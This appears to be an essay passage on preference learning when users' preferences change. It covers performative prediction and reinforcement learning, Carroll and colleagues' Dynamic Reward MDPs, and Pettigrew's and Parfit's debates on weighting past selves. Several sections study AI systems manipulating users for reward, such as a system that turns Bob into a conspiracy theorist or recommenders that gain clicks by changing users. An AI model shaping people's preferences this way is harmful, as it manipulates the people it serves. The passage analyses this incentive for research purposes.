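*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to policies that change both the rewards and the effects of actions. In its simplest example, a policy takes action a with probability p and action b otherwise. The reward is 0.5 − εp for a and 0.5 + εp for b. Always taking b is stable and earns 0.5 per step. Setting p = 1/4 earns 0.5 + ε/8 per step, because occasionally taking a increases the reward for b, much as a user might appreciate short answers more after an occasional long one. Retraining wouldn't keep this better policy, since b has the higher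 reward at every step.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if a penalty in the policy's objective is large enough, but the required size grows very quickly. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the penalty weight must exceed about two million, while the total discounted reward is at most 10 if no single reward exceeds 1. In this case, the theorem guarantees convergence only for a policy that almost ignores the reward.

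*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which the reward for each action equals the probability that the policy takes it. Retraining stays at the initial policy, which chooses all four actions equally often and earns 0.25 per step, and the paper's method does better. Without a bonus for randomness, a policy that always takes the same action earns 1 per step. If the rewards were a person's preferences, this policy would do well by making the person like whatever the system already does.

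### Assumptions that preference learning is likely to break

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. But someone who got used to long answers over a year may not return to their old taste a week after the chatbot changes. The assumption also fails when preferences change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) allows the environment to depend on its own previous state as well as on the policy, and proves that retraining still converges under conditions similar to those in the original work.

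People may also react abruptly to small changes in the system. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. A user who always wants whatever the chatbot currently neglects would cause the same problem.

The curvature condition is also hard to meet. The logistic loss is nearly flat for strong preferences, although Hardt's analysis shows that retraining can still converge when the response has the simple form 1 + kx. The problem is worse for policy training without a KL penalty, because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and so has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues show that with a linear loss, retraining can jump between opposite extremes even when the model's influence is arbitrarily small.

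### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Performative prediction describes where repeated fitting leads. It doesn't cover a system that plans several steps ahead and can gain by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues study this case by extending the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions. A Dynamic Reward MDP consists of:

- a set of external states s;
- a set of cognitive states θ, which include anything about the person that affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
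- a set of actions a;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next external and cognitive states;
- a reward function R_θ for every cognitive state.

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can evaluate every step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state. The developer must therefore decide which reward functions to count at each step, a choice that doesn't arise in an ordinary MDP because it has only one.

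In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Reward according to influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's rewards as he feels them at each step. Over H steps, doing nothing gives a total of 10H. Always showing conspiracy theories gives −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. For two steps, the totals are 20 and 0, so the system does nothing. For three steps, they are 30 and 100, so the system influences Bob by showing him conspiracy theories.

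Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective. Each click reflects the user's cognitive state at that moment, but the system adds up the clicks as if they all came from one fixed reward, so it can also get more clicks by changing the user.

A static fit to comparisons can create a similar incentive. Bob's preferences are strong enough that his choices contain almost no noise, so a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled comparisons from many people like him follows the majority. Once more than half the comparisons come from influenced users, the fitted reward favours conspiracy theories for everyone. A policy trained on that reward influences the remaining users, and their new choices then agree with it. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining need not undo this change, because influenced Bob wants to stay as he is.

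Comparisons do protect against influence that raises a person's reward for every action equally. In another example, a person's reward is 5 for inaction and 0 for influence in their natural state, and 25 and 20 once influenced. The person prefers inaction by 5 in both states, but over ten steps a system that maximises felt reward can earn 185 by influencing them, compared with 50 for doing nothing. A single reward fitted to comparisons between the two actions would be higher for inaction, because comparisons measure only the gap of 5. Ratings or engagement data would also include the additional 20.

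### Eight objectives and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgment counts. The table gives the best policy under each when Bob starts in his natural state. It assumes the system plans at least three steps ahead, except under the myopic objective.

| Objective | Reward that judges each step | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the one he has at that step | influenced | favours making people easier to please |
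| Final | the one he has at the end | influenced | ignores all his earlier judgments |
| Initial | the one he has at the start | left alone | can prevent later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts | those he would have had without the system | left alone | can't improve on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time | the current one, if the policy doesn't alter its course | left alone | often allows only inaction |
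| Myopic | the current one, looking one step ahead | left alone | misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | one that the developer considers correct | depends on the choice | requires someone to choose |
| ParetoUD | all of them, each compared with inaction | left alone | often allows only inaction |

Under the initial-reward objective, the system gains nothing by changing the reward used to evaluate it, but it can still change the person as a side effect. In an example based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that optimizes for his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

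Planning only one step ahead isn't safe either. Clickbait earns an immediate click but reduces trust later, so a system has to plan further ahead to avoid it. Retraining can also make a system that seems to plan one step ahead behave as if it had a long horizon. Suppose a recommender picks each video by its predicted effect on the watch time of the whole session. It makes one choice at a time, but the prediction depends on what it will recommend afterwards, and every retraining updates that prediction. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, this process converges to the policy a long-horizon planner would choose.

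ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows a policy only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This still allows some influence. If someone is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and all their possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, the system may encourage either career. With Bob, it allows only inaction, because natural Bob objects to any exposure.

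Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either permit influence that seems wrong or are too cautious to be useful. They use small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would in practice. They also assume the developer knows every reward function and how people move between them, so better data wouldn't remove the trade-off.

Updating the target more often doesn't remove the problem either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant that aims at its current estimate of a user's preferences still fails to account for how the user may change.

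### What the data can reveal

At a fixed point, the usual checks for drift don't detect any. Early and late comparisons agree, repeated questions get consistent answers, and the reward model predicts new choices as well as their randomness allows. A gap of 2 could come from a natural preference of 1 with k = 0.5, a natural preference of 0.5 with k = 0.75, or a natural preference of 2 that the system never affected. No number of comparisons made at the fixed point can distinguish these cases. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about goals: satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want.

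The rounds before the fixed point contain more information. Hardt shows that two successive changes in the estimate are enough to determine the strength of the feedback, k. In the example, the estimate rises by 1 and then by 0.5, so k = 0.5/1 = 0.5, and the natural preference is 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. This works only if the estimate is still changing and nothing else is. If a user's taste rose from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 for outside reasons, the same calculation would wrongly attribute the change to the system.

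When some users leave, it can look as if users' preferences have changed. Suppose half the users have a gap of +2 in favor of detailed answers and the other half have a gap of −2, and those who want brief answers gradually leave a chatbot that gives long ones. The fitted gap rises from 0 to 2 although nobody has changed their mind. Following the same people over time, including those who leave, would reveal this.

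The log alone can't separate the system's effect on preferences from outside drift. A randomly chosen comparison group that doesn't use the system makes this possible, because outside drift affects both groups. If users have a gap of 2 and the comparison group has a gap of 1, the system's effect is 1 and k is 1/2. Detecting an effect this large at two standard errors would take about 54 independent comparisons in each group. With k = 0.05, it would take about 15,000.

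The group must stay separate, which is difficult when the system is widely used. If its members absorbed a quarter of the estimate's value through friends and the media, compared with the half that users absorb, their gap would be 1.5 and the estimate of k would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Asking them to judge the chatbot's answers also exposes them to it, so a developer would have to ask few questions. The developer would also have to define "no system", because a website without a recommender still has to show its content in some order. Carroll and colleagues have the same difficulty with the inaction policy that their definition of influence relies on.

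A developer who can't withhold the system can instead give different groups slightly different versions. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) estimates a population's response by comparing nearby deployments in this way. In the example, versions trained on estimates of 1.9 and 2.1 would produce gaps of 1.95 and 2.05, which again gives k = 0.5. But detecting such a small difference takes about 7,600 comparisons per group. The method also measures only the response near the current model, so it can't show what people would want without the system.

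Withdrawing the system from some users would test whether its effects last. If their gap returned from 2 to 1, it would be reasonable to assume, as the theory does, that people respond only to the current model. If it stayed at 2, restoring the old model would not restore the old preference.

None of these experiments can determine whether an influence was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues describe a tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges beforehand but is glad of them once she has more energy. Her rewards are numerically identical to Bob's. A comparison group would show the same effect in both cases, although many people would welcome the trainer's influence on her and object to the influence on Bob.

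## Whether an average over time is ever the right target

A static fit gives a choice from last year the same weight as one from yesterday. This looks like a mistake if the aim is to serve the user's current preferences, but some philosophers argue that a person's former preferences should keep some influence. If they are right, a mixture of old and new preferences could be a better target than current preferences alone.

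### The case for counting past selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that people should make decisions using a weighted average of their past, present and future utilities. Utilities, like rewards, are numbers for how much someone values an outcome.

The argument assumes that a person is like a company, with successive selves taking turns as chief executive. The self in charge decides for all of them, and any self whose values the decision ignores has grounds for complaint. But every self wants to get the facts right, so none has grounds to object if the current self relies on the latest information. Pettigrew therefore averages utilities but uses only current beliefs.

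The argument also works only if past selves can benefit. Pettigrew describes Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to teach her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going, but it seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Pettigrew thinks this would benefit the grandmother even though she will never know. *Prudence and past selves* (2018) also argues that people can benefit their past selves.

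Pettigrew claims that people who have justly benefited from someone's sacrifices should give some weight to that person's preferences. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, then suddenly lost interest and now wants to study physics. Her earlier work helped her win a university place, so when friends invite her to join a band, she should give some weight to what her past selves wanted.

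One objection is that Roshni's grandmother never stopped valuing education, whereas Blandine abandoned music. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves didn't abandon music either, because they still valued it when they ceased to exist. This reply will convince only readers who already accept the comparison with a company.

The claim about sacrifice also covers fewer cases than it seems to, because Pettigrew excludes acts done with the expectation or intention of getting something in return. Without that exclusion, people could create obligations by doing favours in the hope of a return. If the young Blandine practised in order to become a musician, she was making an investment, which creates no obligation. Pettigrew therefore has to suppose that she only wanted to give her later self a good set of options. Users who compare chatbot answers rarely sacrifice anything for their later selves.

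Pettigrew is arguing mainly against the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought that past values should never count. A single convincing case in which they should count would refute Brandt, but it wouldn't show that every past preference should count.

### The case against past desires

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who plans to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if they still feel like it then. If they no longer do, the earlier desire gives them no reason to swim.

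This matters a great deal for reward learning, because most preferences about chatbot answers are probably conditional in this way. A user who picked a detailed answer in March wanted detail then, but probably did not want to keep getting it in November if they had stopped liking it by then. Pettigrew could accept this, since a past self who had no wishes about November has no grounds to object to the answers given then.

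Other preferences are meant to last. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food. She made the first request for this situation, so changing her mind doesn't by itself cancel it.

Parfit's harder cases involve desires of this kind. Suppose someone works for fifty years to save Venice, then stops caring about it. If desires count equally whenever a person has them, and stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, the desire to save Venice could outweigh all the person's later desires. It would then be irrational to stop donating to save Venice. From age 7 to 24, Parfit himself wanted to be a poet, whatever else he might want later. He thinks most people would find it hard to believe that this gives him a strong reason to write poems now.

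People can also lose a desire because they reject the value judgement behind it, and Parfit finds it plausible that they can then ignore the earlier desire. Franklin-Hall (2024) develops this idea in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, arguing that a person's current values are normally a revision of their earlier ones, so weighing the two against each other treats a view the person has rejected as if they still held it.

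Franklin-Hall makes an exception for people who can no longer understand what they used to value. On this view, how a preference ended matters more than how long it lasted. For example, Ms. Bell, who has dementia, happily gives away heirlooms she once wanted to keep in the family. She hasn't reconsidered that wish, so it still has some bearing on her interests.

A more modest argument for averaging is that people have no guarantee that their latest values are their best. Parfit takes this argument seriously but notes that it proves too much, because the same doubt would support giving weight to the values of other well-informed people, not just to one's own past and future values.

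Parfit's main target is the theory that people should give equal weight to all the desires they have over their lives. Its defenders could drop past desires, but they would then have to explain why future desires count equally, since people don't have those now either. A developer who discounts old comparisons but trains an assistant to serve predicted future preferences would similarly have to explain why the two are treated differently.

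One answer is that the future user will have to live with the results. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who would prefer to be single if married and married if single. Bykvist argues that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it. If we extend this to dates, the user's preferences in March don't count in November, because the user as they were in March will never read November's answers. This works well for preferences about experiences, but less well for a preference that Venice survive, which people can have without expecting to see the city.

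### People and dates

Averaging over people and averaging over dates use the same formula, but they differ morally. Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer detailed answers by 2 units of reward, and the other 30 prefer brief ones by 2. The average reward gap is 0.8 in favour of detail. If everyone gets detailed answers, 70 users benefit, and the other 30 can complain that the majority outvoted them.

The time-average gap in the running example is also 0.8, but a detailed answer now leaves the current user worse off by 2 and can't benefit the user in the period when they liked detail. The average favors the past preference even though nobody may still hold it and the only person affected prefers the opposite. If the target follows the current preference instead, it is hard to say who has been wronged, unless the earlier preference was about the present, as Alice's was.

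This contrast depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) argues that identity consists of physical and psychological connections that can be stronger or weaker. When the connections are weak, we may regard a later self almost as another person. The comparison with a group is then more apt, but past commitments are also less binding, so the argument doesn't clearly favour either side.

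Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI system can also influence the later preferences that go into the average. Pettigrew's rule would sometimes recommend doing so. In one of the book's examples, a diner can take a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet and then eat the sorbet, or take one that makes them hate chocolate ice cream and then eat the ice cream. The first option is obviously better, although the diner would like chocolate more than lemon after either pill.

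The same rule is harder to accept in the case of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Given Bob's rewards before and after the influence, the rule favours influencing him if his influenced self gets more than 55% of the weight. Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to selves who share few of the current self's values. That would probably stop the rule from favouring the influence, but the result depends entirely on the weights.

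### The wrong weights

Even someone who accepts Pettigrew's argument should reject the average that a static fit produces. Pettigrew weights a person's selves at different times by how closely they are connected through sacrifices, shared memories and beliefs, and shared values. In a static fit, the weights depend on how many labels the developer collected at each date and how close the comparisons were, and neither is a reason to favour one self over another.

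Suppose the user in the running example thinks their past self deserves a quarter of the weight and their current self three quarters. The target gap is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−2) = −1, so the reward should favor brief answers. The static fit gives +0.63. Reweighting the comparisons to match the user's view would give −0.80, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude, because the fit averages probabilities rather than gaps. To get −1, the developer would have to fit each period separately and average the two gaps with those weights.

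Fitting each period separately would still leave a problem of scale. If the user only answered more carefully in the second period, the fitted gap for that period would be larger, and the extra care would count as a stronger preference in the average. Averaging utilities across a person's selves at different times requires a common scale, and Pettigrew notes that some philosophers doubt there is one.

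The static fit also handles the strength of preferences poorly. On the theories Parfit discusses, a stronger desire counts for more, but a very strong preference affects the fit only a little more than a strong one does.

A static fit also averages beliefs, because a user's choice between answers reflects both what they want and what they think each answer will do for them. Pettigrew's method would keep the old wants and discard the old beliefs, but a reward fitted to those choices doesn't separate the two.

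### Three test cases

A developer could aim for a person's latest, earliest or average preference, or for their considered preference, the one they would hold when informed, rested and able to reflect. The four targets give different results when preferences change for different reasons.

| Target | View revised after new information | Choices made in fatigue | Taste that returns each season |
|---|---|---|---|
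| Latest | right | wrong if the person ended tired | right until the season changes |
| Earliest | wrong | right if the person started rested | right for part of the year |
| Average | wrong while old choices dominate | right if fatigue was rare | right for one choice that must last all year |
| Considered | right | right | right if the reward can depend on the season |

A user's preference can change because of new information. Suppose a user prefers answers that recommend a herbal sleep remedy, then learns that it interacts badly with their medication. They wanted to sleep safely all along. If the gap reverses as in the running example, the static fit still ranks answers recommending the remedy higher. Pettigrew's average would rank them lower because it uses current beliefs.

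Suppose a user prefers accurate answers by a reward difference of 2 for the first 80% of a long session. For the rest, they are too tired to read closely and prefer shorter, less accurate answers by 1. The static fit gives the accurate answers a reward 1.14 higher, whereas the latest choices favour the shorter ones. Averaging does better here than following the most recent data, and discounting older choices would make the result worse.

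It is hard to tell fatigue from a real change in preferences. Pettigrew discusses a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed, and suggests that fear is making him go against values he still holds. Suppose instead that a woman converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Her change seems sincere. Both ask for a priest, so their choices alone don't distinguish them. Anyone who decides which preferences count as "considered" could also dismiss a sincere change because they dislike it.

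Targeting the latest preference has a similar weakness when someone else caused the change. In a later paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's concern that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

A user who likes soup in winter and salad in summer hasn't changed their mind. Suppose this user must choose one meal subscription for the whole year, and prefers soup by 3 in the six winter months and salad by 1 in the six summer months. The average over the year favours soup by 1, and it is the right target because the user will eat the meals in both seasons.

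An average over time is easiest to defend when one decision has to serve several future periods. The weights should then reflect how long the user will live with the choice in each season, not how many comparisons were collected in it. A static fit to comparisons collected evenly across the seasons favours soup by 0.45, but if four fifths of them came from summer, it would favour salad by 0.38. Past data can still help estimate the user's future preferences in each season.

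### Asking people again

Keswani and colleagues conclude from the kidney-allocation study that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those caused by fatigue or inattention. They suggest two ways to handle participants whose answers kept fluctuating. If a participant's preferences are still forming, researchers could present more scenarios and wait for them to settle. If the participant is deliberately weighing many factors each time, the system could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies to them. Keswani and colleagues also want researchers to collect people's reasons along with their choices.

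In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose asking for feedback twice. Their browser extension, BITE, asks users to rate a chatbot conversation on six qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness. When it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it asks whether the conversation influenced the user's decision and whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Users can also share their browsing history from the time in between.

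In a two-week trial, eight people had 182 recorded conversations, 71 of which led to a follow-up. Trust ratings changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards. Participants attributed the changes to checking other sources and revisiting their options, rather than to the passage of time. This kind of information could distinguish a revised belief from a new taste.

The statistical evidence is weak. With six independent tests, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance about 26% of the time. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also encourage them to change it. BITE doesn't establish which rating is correct, either. A later rating may be better informed, but it could also reflect bad luck, as when a sensible travel plan fails because of a storm.
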